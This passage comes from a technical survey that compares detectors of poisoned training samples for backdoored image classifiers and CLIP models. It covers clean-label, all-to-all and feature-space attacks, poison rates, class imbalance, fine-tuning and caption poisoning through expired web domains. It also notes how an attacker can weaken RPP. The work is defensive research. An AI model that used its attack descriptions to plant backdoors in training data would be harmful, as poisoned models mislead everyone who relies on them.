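Input-Aware, another sample-specific attack, uses more conspicuous triggers. Yuan and colleagues found that STRIP caught only 0.8% of its samples and Anti-Backdoor Learning only 0.2%. They think STRIP failed because the model's predictions were as uncertain on overlaid poisoned images as on overlaid clean ones. A trigger made for one image may stop working when another image covers it. The model also learns these triggers slowly, so Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for unusually low losses early in training, misses them. AGPD found 88.3% of the samples, and SCAn, an older method that compares feature distributions across classes, found 99.2%.

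In Pan and colleagues' tests, WaNet was the hardest of the seven attacks for ASSET to detect. Confusion Training, however, detected it consistently, with a TPR between 95.8% and 98.4% and an FPR of no more than 3.2% in three papers. SCALE-UP, which brightens the image but keeps the warp, found only 26.3% of the poisoned samples and flagged 30.7% of the clean ones. MSPC found 55.1% of the poisoned samples, and IBD-PSC, which scales the model's parameters instead of the pixels, found almost all of them.

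There is much less evidence on triggers that recolour or restyle the whole photograph. CD-L's AUROC of 89.0% on DFST is not directly comparable with the 57.5% that Pal and colleagues measured for MSPC, because the two tests used different settings. None of the five papers in the table tested DFST or the Nashville filter, so it is unclear how well Telltale, AGPD or SCR would find them.

### Clean-label attacks

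No general statement about clean-label attacks holds, because detectors that find one of them often miss the next. Yang and colleagues tested four on CIFAR-10. BAAT uses a visual attribute as a trigger that differs between images, and COMBAT trains a network to generate its triggers. Each cell gives the TPR and then the FPR, in percent:

| Detector | Label-Consistent | SIG | BAAT | COMBAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
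| PSBD | 95.8 / 21.9 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 0.2 / 26.4 | 14.1 / 25.8 |
| FLARE | 100 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 20.3 | 0.2 / 21.1 |
| AGPD | 0.0 / 15.7 | 100 / 11.6 | 0.0 / 3.3 | 0.0 / 18.2 |
| Confusion Training | 100 / 1.0 | 99.4 / 3.3 | 100 / 4.9 | 90.8 / 1.7 |
| SCR | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 1.7 | 100 / 2.4 | 100 / 0.7 |

On SIG, BAAT and COMBAT, PSBD flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones, so removing the flagged images would have increased the share of poisoned images in the dataset. PSBD relies on poisoned images keeping their labels better than clean ones under dropout, and these results suggest the reverse was true.

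AGPD flagged thousands of clean images in the Label-Consistent and COMBAT tests without catching any poisoned ones, probably because it chose the wrong classes as targets. It caught every poisoned image in the SIG test, but it may have done so by flagging the whole target class. Its FPR of 11.6% corresponds to about 5,700 clean images, more than the 4,500 clean images in the target class. Yuan and colleagues also caught every poisoned image when they tested AGPD on SIG, with an FPR of only 0.04%, but they had poisoned half of the target class instead of a tenth.

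Confusion Training did well on all four attacks here, and on Label-Consistent in Pan and colleagues' test. But Hou and colleagues report that it flagged nothing on Label-Consistent, which suggests that its check for suspicious classes failed in their run.

An attack can evade detectors that rely on feature representations and still be easy to detect with other methods. One example is CTRL, which was designed for self-supervised learning and has a trigger that alters the frequencies in an image. Yuan and colleagues used it as a clean-label attack on an ordinary classifier. Activation Clustering, Beatrix, SCAn and Spectral Signatures each found less than 1% of the poisoned samples, because these overlapped with clean ones in the feature representation. Cognitive Distillation found 99.4% with an FPR of 0.6%, and STRIP found 99.8% with an FPR of 9.5%.

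Narcissus remains the most important gap. Gao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both found that ASSET detects most Narcissus samples and Confusion Training very few. Telltale detected about 96% of the samples with a false-positive rate of 0.6%, but it needed unusually long training. Hou, Yuan and Yang and their colleagues did not test Narcissus, so SCR's excellent results on other clean-label attacks do not show that it would detect this one.

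### Attacks that hide in the feature space

When Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with Adaptive-Blend, AGPD found 97.0% of the poisoned samples, close to SCR's 98.6%, and PSBD found 90.4%. PSBD also wrongly flagged 21.5% of the clean images, compared with 0.2% for AGPD. SPECTRE found 83.4% of the poisoned samples, but Yang and colleagues had given it the target class and the number of poisoned samples, which a defender would not know.

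AGPD's success fits its central idea that two images can have similar features while the model's gradients for them point in different directions. Yuan and colleagues checked this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are further apart. For the ordinary Blended attack, the best layer gave a score of 0.49 for features and 0.70 for gradients. Gradients also scored higher than features for BadNets, SSBA and their low-frequency attack, but by a smaller margin.

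Their own test of Adaptive-Blend is less informative because they poisoned 10% of the dataset, or 5,000 images, and Qi and colleagues found that the attack becomes much less stealthy as the number of mislabelled samples approaches 1,000. SCAn found 99.2% of the samples in Yuan and colleagues' test, but in Yang and colleagues' test it could not even identify the target class.

In Yuan and colleagues' test, ASSET found 97.2% of the poisoned images, its only high TPR on CIFAR-10 there, but it also flagged 39.5% of the clean images. In Gao and colleagues' test, which had far fewer poisoned samples, it found 65.3%. Cognitive Distillation flagged no images in Yuan and colleagues' test, which reflects its cut-off more than how well it ranks the images. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 73.7% of the poisoned images and flagged 39.7% of the clean ones.

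### Several target classes

An all-to-all attack requires the model to recognise the object as well as the trigger. This undermines detectors that rely on the trigger still working when the rest of the image is unrecognisable.

Hou and colleagues confirmed this by scaling the pixels and the model's parameters. The model's confidence in its original prediction hardly changed on images poisoned by an ordinary BadNets attack, but with the all-to-all version it often fell by nearly 100 percentage points, much as it did for clean images.

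Against seven all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP found 4% to 33% of the poisoned samples, MSPC 11% to 15%, and IBD-PSC 8% to 35%. MSPC flagged clean samples at similar rates, so it did no better than random flagging. FLARE found at least 95.8% of the poisoned samples in every case, with almost no false alarms.

Confusion Training found at most 15.5% of the poisoned samples in these tests, whereas Qi and colleagues had reported 86.6% for an all-to-all attack. The two results are hard to reconcile, but even 86.6% is lower than the method's usual TPR on single-target attacks.

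Attacks with random wrong labels produced similar failures. FLARE again did much better than the others, although it found only 80.5% of the WaNet samples.

AGPD is the other detector with good results on all-to-all attacks. It found 97.3% of the poisoned samples for BadNets and 98.1% for SSBA, with an FPR of 0.02% for both. However, the evidence for FLARE and AGPD on these attacks comes from the teams that developed them. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work on SCR.

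Yuan and colleagues also tested five attacks that each had five source classes and five target classes. Four of the attacks used one trigger for all five pairs of classes, and the fifth used a different trigger for each pair. On average, AGPD found 97.4% of the poisoned samples, Cognitive Distillation found 64.0% and ASSET found 22.6%.

Activation Clustering, one of the oldest detectors, did surprisingly well on these five attacks, averaging 86.9% compared with 6.6% on the twelve attacks in the main test. It splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect. With a 10% poison rate and one target class, that class contains roughly as many poisoned images as clean ones, so the smaller cluster may not be the poisoned one. With five target classes, each has about 1,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, so the poisoned cluster is the smaller one.

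### Triggers that work on only some classes

TaCT is the usual example of a source-specific attack, or partial backdoor, in which the trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. TaCT does this with cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

In Gao and colleagues' test of such an attack, Confusion Training found 96.8% of the poisoned samples and Telltale found 97.6%. In Yang and colleagues' test of TaCT, Confusion Training found 82.7% and SCR found 99.8%. SCR's false positive rate in that test was 5.9%, its highest on CIFAR-10. Cover samples probably contribute to this because they carry the trigger but count as clean, although SCR can flag only those in the classes it marks as suspicious.

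In Yuan and colleagues' test, Cognitive Distillation flagged 80.5% of TaCT's poisoned samples, but also 53.9% of the clean images. On Tiny ImageNet it flagged more than 99% of both, so its near-perfect true positive rate there doesn't show that it can tell poisoned images from clean ones.

### Datasets with more classes

Success on CIFAR-10 often doesn't carry over to datasets with more classes. Yang and colleagues tested the same detectors on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. Not all the attacks worked on these datasets, so the averages cover slightly different attacks:

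| Detector | CIFAR-10, average TPR | CIFAR-100, average TPR | Tiny ImageNet, average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 74.1% | 54.8% | 53.0% |
| FLARE | 41.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% |
| AGPD | 71.2% | 43.3% | 63.9% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% |
| SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Individual results vary even more than these averages. Confusion Training missed every Adaptive-Blend sample on CIFAR-10, but found 98.6% of them on CIFAR-100 and 85.0% on Tiny ImageNet. PSBD found 90.4% on CIFAR-10, but only 9.6% on CIFAR-100 and 3.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

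One reason may be that the same poison rate has a much larger effect on a small class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so poisoning 1% of the dataset with a dirty-label attack adds about 500 images to the target class, roughly doubling its size. In CIFAR-10, the same number of poisoned images would make up about a tenth of the class.

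## What happens when very few or very many samples are poisoned?

The poison rate alone is a poor predictor of how hard an attack is to detect. A rate of 1% means 500 images in CIFAR-10 but about 13,000 in ImageNet, and the poisoned images may make up a small part of the target class or most of it.

### From 25 to 25,000 poisoned images

Pan and colleagues poisoned between 25 and 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then counted the poisoned images that remained after filtering. In each cell, the first number is for BadNets and the second for Blended:

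| Poisoned images | ASSET | Confusion Training | SPECTRE | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.05%) | 0 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 23 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 22 / 25 |
| 500 (1%) | 17 / 2 | 0 / 16 | 23 / 44 | 37 / 86 | 416 / 49 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 13 / 0 | 20 / 33 | 109 / 5 | 109 / 6 | 238 / 866 |
| 10,000 (20%) | 7 / 13 | 16 / 3,659 | 170 / 27 | 817 / 226 | 1,086 / 306 |
| 25,000 (50%) | 4 / 8 | 25,000 / 25,000 | 158 / 1,023 | 7,963 / 9,568 | 774 / 1,514 |

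ASSET never left more than 17 poisoned images undetected. Confusion Training was slightly better in two of the low-rate tests, but it missed more than a third of the Blended samples at a 20% poisoning rate and every poisoned sample at 50%.

Pan and colleagues count a defence as failed if more than 30 poisoned images remain, because they found that this many still gave an ASR above 30%. By this standard ASSET passed all ten tests and Confusion Training failed four. No detector can fail when the attacker has poisoned only 25 images, so Spectral Signatures passed such a test even though it found none of them.

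The number of poisoned images an attack needs also varies too much for a single limit to suit every attack. Narcissus reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.7% with 25 poisoned images. With WaNet, ASSET missed about 465 of 5,000 poisoned images, but the retrained model's ASR was only 1.9%.

The counts also leave out false alarms, and a detector that flagged the whole dataset would leave no poisoned images. In the main tests, at poisoning rates of up to 10%, Spectral Signatures flagged about 1.5 times as many images as the attacker poisoned. If it followed the same rule at 50%, it flagged 37,500 of the 50,000 images. Flagging that many at random would leave about 6,250 poisoned images, fewer than Spectral Signatures left with either attack.

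Most older detectors leave fewer poisoned images in the data at low poison rates, and Pan and colleagues conclude that they work better at those rates. But the share of poisoned images they miss is often no smaller. With BadNets, SPECTRE missed 92% of the poisoned images at the lowest rate, about 4% at a rate of 5%, and less than 1% at the highest.

### When poisoned images outnumber clean ones

Detectors that compare images within a class depend on how much of the target class is poisoned. Suppose an attacker picks CIFAR-10 images at random and relabels them "airplane". At a poison rate of 1%, about 9% of the images labelled "airplane" are poisoned. This share rises to 34% at a rate of 5%, 53% at 10%, 71% at 20% and 91% at 50%.

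In a dataset with K equal-sized classes, poisoned images outnumber clean ones in the target class once the poisoning rate passes 1/(K + 1). This threshold is about 9% for CIFAR-10, 1% for CIFAR-100 and 0.5% for Tiny ImageNet.

Spectral Signatures flags the images furthest from the class average along one direction, so it can flag the wrong images when most of a class is poisoned. Suppose the clean airplanes are at 0 along this direction and the poisoned images are at 1. When 9% of the class is poisoned, the average is 0.09, so the poisoned images are 0.91 away from it and the clean ones 0.09. When 91% is poisoned, these distances are reversed and the detector flags the clean airplanes first.

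Pan and colleagues instead suggest that a higher poison rate brings the features of clean and poisoned images closer together. Both effects may contribute. Neither explains why SPECTRE and Activation Clustering left far fewer poisoned images than Spectral Signatures at a rate of 50%, although they may also have flagged many clean images. Activation Clustering already flagged 40% of the clean images with BadNets at a rate of 5%.

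Confusion Training may have failed at a 50% poison rate for a different reason. Pan and colleagues suspect its fixed settings, which its developers tuned at low poison rates. The method missed exactly 25,000 images, which also suggests that the target class passed its final check.

In another test, Pan and colleagues poisoned 21% of CIFAR-10 using four attacks at once, each with its own target class. Confusion Training found between 82% and 99.6% of each attack's samples and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the clean images. ASSET found between 87% and 100% of each attack's samples and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the clean images. Confusion Training can therefore work when about 20% of the dataset is poisoned, at least when the poisoned images are spread over several classes and triggers.

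ASSET's good result at 50% poisoning fits its design, because it doesn't compare images within a class and its cut-off allows for up to half of the dataset being poisoned.

### When there is little backdoor to detect

When very few samples are poisoned, the model may not learn the trigger, so most detectors have nothing unusual to find. If 25 frog images with a red square are too few to teach the model that the square means "airplane", it may treat them like 25 accidental labelling errors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that both Cognitive Distillation and STRIP can perform worse when an attack barely works, because they rely on how the model's output responds to the image.

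A backdoor that does not form is also less dangerous, so the worst case for a defender is an attack that works with few poisoned images. When each attack used 25 poisoned images, Beatrix found 12 from BadNets but only three from Narcissus. ASSET found all 25 from BadNets, 21 from Blended and 23 from Narcissus. This is good evidence that ASSET can work at very low poisoning rates, although with so few images, each additional miss would lower the TPR by four percentage points.

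Huang and colleagues tested Cognitive Distillation on CIFAR-10 at poison rates from 1% to 10%. Its AUROC was stable for most attacks but dropped slightly for Blended, DFST, Smooth and WaNet when the rate exceeded 5%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures were much more sensitive to the rate.

The frequency detector was also fairly stable, as one would expect, because it doesn't use a model trained on the suspect data. Huang and colleagues trained it on traffic signs with artificial triggers, so the number of poisoned images in CIFAR-10 could not affect its training.

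These tests do not show how Cognitive Distillation handles very rare poisoned samples. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, the attacker had 500 poisoned images, and most of the attacks had a success rate of at least 90%.

As poisoned samples become rarer, false alarms can also make up a larger share of flagged images even if AUROC stays the same. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) accounts for this because it is roughly the average share of flagged images that are poisoned as the defender loosens the threshold. For WaNet on a ResNet-18 at a poison rate of 5%, CD-L had an AUROC of 95.7% but an AUPRC of only 37.0%.

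Detectors that always flag the same share of a dataset, as FCT does with its 5%, have trouble at both extremes.

### Low rates on ImageNet

Some results from early 2026 suggest that input-screening detectors do badly on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes. They are available second-hand from Wizwand's *Backdoor Detection on ImageNet-1K (test)*, a web page that collects benchmark scores. The table gives the AUROC:

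| Poison rate | SCALE-UP | STRIP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 44% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.39% | 46% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.62% | 45% | 42% | 65% |

SCALE-UP and STRIP scored worse than chance at every poisoning rate listed on Wizwand, and IBD-PSC did so at the lowest rate. These figures are weak evidence about the detectors because they are unverified and Wizwand doesn't name the attack or the network.

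They also may not show what happens when few samples are poisoned. In ImageNet, a rate of 0.16% means roughly 2,000 poisoned images, while an average class has about 1,300 images. If the attack had a single target class, poisoned images could have outnumbered clean ones in that class at all three rates.

### Classes of unequal size

The tests described so far mostly use classes of similar size, but real datasets often have a few common classes and many rare ones. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who take images from rare classes and relabel them as the most common class. In this paper, imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest.

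Class imbalance makes this attack easier. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a poison rate of 0.3%, or 18 images, gave an ASR above 95% when one class was 200 times as large as each of the other nine. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing bias towards the common class. The low rate is somewhat misleading, because each rare class had only about 30 images, so the attacker had poisoned about one in 15 of the images from those classes.

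Lin and colleagues then tested detectors on CIFAR-10 with one common class and nine rare ones. Each cell gives the average TPR and then the average FPR over ten attacks, in percent:

| Detector | Common class twice as large | Common class 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 62.2 / 26.0 | 8.0 / 6.1 |
| Confusion Training | 74.8 / 13.3 | 3.7 / 6.5 |
| SCALE-UP | 74.4 / 33.3 | 53.4 / 28.8 |
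| MSPC | 76.7 / 28.2 | 30.9 / 9.8 |
| IBD-PSC | 86.9 / 12.7 | 62.7 / 19.2 |
| RPP | 91.2 / 10.8 | 71.3 / 13.2 |

Severe class imbalance hurt every detector, and ASSET and Confusion Training found almost none of the poisoned samples. Lin and colleagues argue that many detectors rely on statistics for whole classes or datasets, which the common class dominates. The rare classes provide too few images for reliable estimates.

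Two other effects probably contribute. At a ratio of 100, the dataset shrinks to 5,450 images, so a 0.3% poison rate leaves only about 16 poisoned images. About 92% of the clean images belong to the target class, and detectors that look for stable predictions tend to raise false alarms on such images even in balanced datasets.

Imbalance alone also doesn't seem to explain ASSET's low results. With BadNets, it found 53.3% of the poisoned images when the common class was only twice as large, compared with 99.5% in Pan and colleagues' balanced test. Lin and colleagues used a PreActResNet-18, the network on which Yuan and colleagues also found that ASSET performed badly.

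### How RPP works

RPP stands for Randomized Probability Perturbation. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image and measures how much the model's class probabilities change. For an image x, the score is

(1/J) Σ ‖p(x) − p(x + ε_j)‖_∞

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities, ε_j is the noise in the j-th of J copies, and ‖ ‖_∞ picks out the largest change in any one class. If noise changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the largest change is 0.6. A low score is suspicious because triggers tend to survive noise better than ordinary features do. Three noisy copies per image were enough in the experiments.

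To set the threshold, the defender scores n clean images, called the calibration set, and takes the ⌈α(n + 1)⌉-th lowest score, where α is roughly the false positive rate the defender will accept. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, this is the sixth-lowest score. The score of a new clean image from the same distribution is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions around the 100 calibration scores, so the image has about a 6/101 (5.9%) chance of being flagged.

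This method, called conformal calibration, adapts to class imbalance. On house-number photographs (the SVHN dataset), the threshold fell from about 0.5 with balanced classes to about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200. Noise can then barely change an ordinary image's probabilities, so a poisoned image has little room to score lower.

### What RPP guarantees

Lin and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1), or about 6% in this example. In their experiments with these settings, it reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. The random choice of 100 calibration images would normally move the rate by only two or three points, so some of the proof's assumptions must have failed.

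One likely cause is that the calibration set has a different mix of classes from the training data. When Lin and colleagues gave it the same class imbalance, the highest rate on SVHN was 11.6%, compared with 23.9% in the main test. Another possible cause is that the model has already learned the clean training images and reacts less to noise on them than on new ones.

The other guarantee concerns poisoned images. Lin and colleagues state that RPP is certain to detect a poisoned image if its trigger δ satisfies

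‖δ‖₂ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the size of the trigger, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and σ is the noise strength. The model gives the target class a probability of p when the trigger is present, and at most q when the image has noise but no trigger. ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score, which Lin and colleagues set to the detection threshold. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The theorem also assumes that noise makes the target class less likely on a poisoned image, which was true of at least 99.6% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images they checked.

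However, the proof does not establish this guarantee. It shows that a poisoned image's score is at least

p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This minimum falls as the trigger gets larger. If the trigger is too small, the minimum is above the threshold and RPP cannot detect the image. A large trigger makes a low score possible, but the score can still be high, for example when noise destroys the trigger. The inequality is therefore necessary for detection but not sufficient.

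The TPRs that Lin and colleagues present as certification results, such as 90.4% to 99.9% for BadNets on CIFAR-10, are better read as ordinary experimental results. They are still good for imbalanced data. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, RPP found 75% to 87% of the poisoned images from six attacks and flagged 11% to 24% of the clean ones.

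An attacker who knows about RPP can weaken it further. Lin and colleagues made the BadNets trigger fainter and raised the poison rate to 10% to keep the ASR above 90%. RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned samples in a balanced dataset, but only 46.5% when the common class was 200 times as large as the others.

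## Do the detectors work beyond image classifiers trained from scratch?

Many developers no longer train a model from scratch on labelled images. In self-supervised learning, a network first learns from a large unlabelled dataset, and the developer then trains only a new last layer on a smaller labelled one. In transfer learning, the developer continues training a network that someone else has trained, using new labelled data, which is called fine-tuning.

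Training without labels and transfer learning both make detection harder. Without labels, a detector cannot compare images within a class or check whether the model still predicts a given label. Transfer learning keeps the labels, but poisoned and clean samples tend to lie closer together in the feature representation.

### Poisoning unlabelled images

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET with four self-supervised learning methods. Three of them, SimCLR, MoCo V3 and BYOL, use contrastive learning, as does D-ST. The fourth, a masked autoencoder (MAE), hides part of each image and learns to restore it. The attacker poisons only the unlabelled images, not the labelled data used to train the last layer.

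The attacker has no labels to change, so they add a trigger to images that already show the target class. The first two triggers, a checkerboard and a coloured square, were each added to half of the target class. The third, CTRL's frequency pattern, was added to 1% of the dataset. The main results table gives the poison rate of the first two attacks as 0.5%, but on CIFAR-10 it must have been 5%, because half of one of the ten classes is 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set, and the published detection rates fit 2,500 poisoned images.

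The checkerboard and square triggers produced weak backdoors. With SimCLR, the poisoned model assigned just over 400 of roughly 4,500 triggered test images to the target class, compared with 79 for a model trained on unpoisoned data. CTRL had an attack success rate of 81.4%. It is designed to exploit the way contrastive learning represents altered copies of an image alike, whereas those alterations probably weaken simpler triggers.

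STRIP and Confusion Training need labels, so Pan and colleagues left them out. They adapted five other detectors, for example by having Activation Clustering and Beatrix treat the whole dataset as one class. ASSET needed no such change because its basic loss uses no labels. Each cell gives the TPR and then the FPR, in percent, for SimCLR on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Checkerboard | Coloured square | CTRL |
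|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 91.5 / 0.7 | 96.0 / 0.3 | 97.4 / 0.7 |
| Beatrix | 0.9 / 7.9 | 2.8 / 7.8 | 73.4 / 2.8 |
| Activation Clustering | 6.7 / 28.6 | 9.9 / 28.4 | 36.8 / 21.3 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 5.8 / 7.6 | 6.2 / 7.6 | 20.2 / 1.3 |
| SPECTRE | 0.6 / 7.9 | 2.4 / 7.8 | 0.4 / 1.5 |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.1 / 7.9 | 0.4 / 7.9 | 1.2 / 1.5 |

ASSET had an average true positive rate of 95.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best rival, Beatrix. On the checkerboard and square triggers, all five rivals flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones. Pan and colleagues think this is because a weak backdoor hardly changes the model's response. The rivals were also used outside the setting they were designed for, so the comparison shows that simple adaptations fail, but a better adaptation might work better.

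ASSET performed similarly with the other training methods. It detected between 91.3% and 98.2% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, and between 88.6% and 98.8% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while wrongly flagging less than 1% of clean samples in every case. When models were retrained on the filtered CIFAR-10 data, the CTRL attack's success rate was below 5% for all four training methods. Pan and colleagues report no results for rival detectors on the ImageNet subset.

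The MAE results suggest that ASSET can detect poisoned images even when the backdoor doesn't work. When the trigger was a checkerboard, the poisoned model assigned 83 triggered test images to the target class, barely more than the 70 assigned by a model trained on clean data. ASSET still found 97.2% of the poisoned images. It seems to have detected the checkerboard itself, which was in the suspect data but not in the reference set.

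ASSET's detector network needs a fixed number of outputs, but a defender with unlabelled data may not know how many classes there will be. The number of outputs made little difference against CTRL. The TPR was between 92.6% and 97.4% with 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 outputs, although the FPR rose to 2.8% with 1,000.

Finding a suitable reference set could be a bigger problem. Pan and colleagues again took 1,000 images from the same source as the training data, but developers often collect unlabelled images from all over the web, and it is much harder to assemble a small clean set that matches such a mixture. Since ASSET depends on a good match, this could limit its use on the datasets for which self-supervised learning is most attractive.

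### Fine-tuning an existing model

In the transfer-learning tests, the attacker poisoned a fine-tuning set of about 5,000 images. Pan and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet and retrained either all the layers or only the last one. They used BadNets and Sleeper Agent when retraining all the layers, and Blended and Hidden Trigger when retraining only the last, because those attacks worked in those settings. Hidden Trigger is a clean-label attack that makes its poisoned images resemble triggered images in the feature representation.

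When Pan and colleagues plotted the feature representations, poisoned and clean samples overlapped more after fine-tuning than after training from scratch. They attribute this to what the network had already learned. Retraining only the last layer is an extreme case, because the layers that compute the features don't change. A detector that uses those features then depends on how layers that were never trained on the trigger represent it.

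The table gives the TPR in percent for each attack on CIFAR-10, and the averages on CIFAR-10 and STL-10:

| Detector | BadNets, all layers | Sleeper Agent, all layers | Blended, last layer | Hidden Trigger, last layer | CIFAR-10 average | STL-10 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 98.7 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
| SPECTRE | 85.1 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 70.4 | 39.1 |
| Confusion Training | 94.6 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 94.0 |
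| Beatrix | 64.4 | 66.8 | 13.1 | 89.6 | 58.5 | 76.9 |
| STRIP | 92.3 | 25.6 | 67.1 | 35.6 | 55.2 | 51.8 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 59.8 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 61.2 | 54.7 | 72.3 |

In their abstract, Pan and colleagues claim a lead of 33.2 percentage points over the best existing method in transfer learning. Their tables don't support this figure. On CIFAR-10, ASSET leads the best rival, SPECTRE, by 26.8 points. On STL-10, the best rival is Confusion Training, and the lead is only 2.8 points. The closest match to the claim is ASSET's lead of 33.4 points over Confusion Training on CIFAR-10, but Confusion Training wasn't the best rival there. (The matching claim of 69.3 points for self-supervised learning is correct.)

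Confusion Training's low average on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the Blended attack, where it flagged nothing, although it found 98.7% of the poisoned samples from the same attack on STL-10. Over the other three CIFAR-10 attacks, it found an average of 85.0% of the poisoned samples, and ASSET found 96.5%. ASSET's advantage in transfer learning therefore depends heavily on the dataset. ASSET also flagged far fewer clean images on CIFAR-10, an average of 0.5% compared with 5.3% for Confusion Training.

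Even a small difference in TPR can determine whether the attack works. In the Blended test on STL-10, Confusion Training missed about 13 of 1,000 poisoned images, and the retrained model had an ASR of 90.2%. ASSET missed about four, and the ASR was 1.4%.

Gao and colleagues tested Telltale in a similar setting. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 250 of them poisoned, and Telltale found 99.5% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.5% of the clean ones. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the full ImageNet dataset with a trigger that worked on only one source class. Telltale found 98.7% of those poisoned samples and flagged 0.75% of the clean ones. Neither test compared Telltale with another detector.

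### Images with captions

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) trains one network on images and another on their captions, so that an image and its caption get similar representations. An attacker can add a trigger to some images and give them false captions, such as "a photo of a banana", which act as wrong labels.

Backdoor attacks on contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP) need very few poisoned samples. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, by the group behind Cognitive Distillation, used the 2.3 million captioned web images still available from the CC3M dataset. Poisoning 0.01% of them, about 230 images, with a patch gave an attack success rate of 100%. Such an attack is practical because curators often distribute web datasets only as lists of links, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the images it hosted. Earlier research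 found that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two much larger web datasets this way for $60.

Cognitive Distillation measures how much of an image the model needs, while the newer method measures how isolated the image's feature representation is. Poisoned images share a trigger and form a tight cluster far from the clean ones. But the detector compares each image only with a random batch of 1,024. At a poison rate of 0.01%, there is about a 90% chance that a poisoned image is the only one in its batch, so its nearest neighbours there are distant clean images.

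The simplest score is the distance d_k to the k-th nearest neighbour. A second score, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), also considers how crowded the surroundings are:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d_k(q)/d_k(o)

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o of image q. If q is 0.8 away from its k-th neighbour and each of its neighbours is 0.4 away from its own, the score is 2. A clean image in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

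The researchers tested nine backdoor attacks and one attack that targets a single image. They used two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The table gives the AUROC in percent for six of the attacks and the average of all ten:

| Attack | Cognitive Distillation, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ResNet-50 | Cognitive Distillation, ViT | SLOF, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.2 | 99.9 | 8.4 | 96.4 |
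| Patch, clean-label | 48.7 | 97.1 | 50.3 | 71.5 |
| Blended | 99.6 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 88.4 |
| SIG | 99.1 | 99.7 | 80.1 | 97.3 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 99.9 | 45.7 | 96.6 |
| Nashville | 98.3 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 97.7 |
| Average of ten | 93.4 | 99.4 | 62.2 | 92.4 |

With the ResNet-50, Cognitive Distillation did well on every attack except the clean-label one, in which the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention the target. The researchers suggest that a good mask is harder to find with these varied captions than when all the poisoned images have captions from the same template.

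Some attacks barely worked on the vision transformer (the ASR was 12.2% for WaNet and 19.0% for the clean-label attack), so poor detection there matters less. But the patch attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and Cognitive Distillation's AUROC against it was only 8.4%. Poisoned images almost always had larger masks than clean ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. SLOF also did somewhat worse with this network. A defender can avoid the problem by cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other network on the result.

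The neighbour-based methods are also faster. On the same hardware, they scored CC3M in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. All of these methods also need a model trained on the suspect data, and training it took about 100 hours on one A100 graphics card.

The explanation for why the method works assumes that poisoned images are rare. At a poison rate of 10%, a batch would contain about 100 of them, and the k = 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image could all be poisoned too. The researchers report that detection still works at that rate, but it probably requires a larger k.

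Deleting the most isolated 1% of CC3M stopped the patch attack, but it removed about 23,000 images, of which at most 230 were poisoned. Even deleting 10% hardly changed the model's accuracy, partly because many of the isolated images were useless, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available".

Among the most isolated images in the unpoisoned dataset, the researchers also found 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They recovered a trigger pattern for that caption from their own model and from a public one trained on a larger dataset. Adding the pattern to ImageNet photographs changed the prediction to the cake caption 92% of the time in their model and 99% in the public one. Nobody is known to have planted these pictures, so this is another case in which ordinary data behaves like an attack.

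### Sound, text and age estimates

Many of the detectors depend on something specific to images, such as brightness or rotation. Telltale uses only the record of each sample's loss, which exists for any kind of data. Gao and colleagues tested it on five datasets outside image classification:

| Task | Model | Trigger | Poison rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
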